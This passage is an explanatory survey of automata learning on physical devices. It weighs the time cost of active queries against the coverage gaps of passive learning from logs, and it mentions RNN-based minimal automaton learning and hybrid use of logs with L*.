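Querying a device takes longer than querying a simulated automaton, which is almost instant. The experimenter must also reset the device before each membership query so that every query starts from the same initial state. If a query and its reset took one second together, the 888 queries that L* used for "arbiter" would take 15 minutes, the 266,715 for "ordered-visits" about three days, and the million for "storage-GF-64" twelve days. For devices that can't be reset, Rivest and Schapire showed how to use homing sequences, which are input sequences whose outputs identify the state the machine ends up in.

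*Model-Based Testing IoT Communication via Active Automata Learning* (2019) names long response times as a main challenge in learning how networked devices communicate. Hosseinkhani and Leucker add that active learning may require almost unlimited access to the system, which its owner may not grant. A passive learner can use existing logs instead.

But logs mostly record ordinary behaviour. *Fingerprinting and Analysis of Bluetooth Devices with Automata Learning* (2022) warns that a passive learner may generalise badly to unusual behaviour that the data does not cover. In earlier work, the same researchers had found that passive learning from random input sequences needed a significantly larger data set than active learning to cover the same behaviour. Active learning cannot feasibly try every possible message, however, so researchers group the messages into a small set of abstract inputs.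 This keeps k low, but the learned automaton can then show only the distinctions they chose to keep.

Some passive learners may need less data than the classical ones. *Learning minimal automata with recurrent neural networks* (2024) describes a network that must represent its state as one of a limited number of automaton states. The network starts with about as many states as the prefix tree of the recorded traces. Whenever training produces a smaller automaton that fits the traces, the method trains a new network with that many states. The method found suitable automata for the Tomita languages and for Bluetooth devices, and the paper reports that it generalised well from sparser data than traditional passive algorithms.

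An experimenter can also combine the two approaches. Hosseinkhani and Leucker note that active algorithms such as L* can easily take in existing logs at the start. The algorithm then doesn't need to query the device for answers that the logs already contain.
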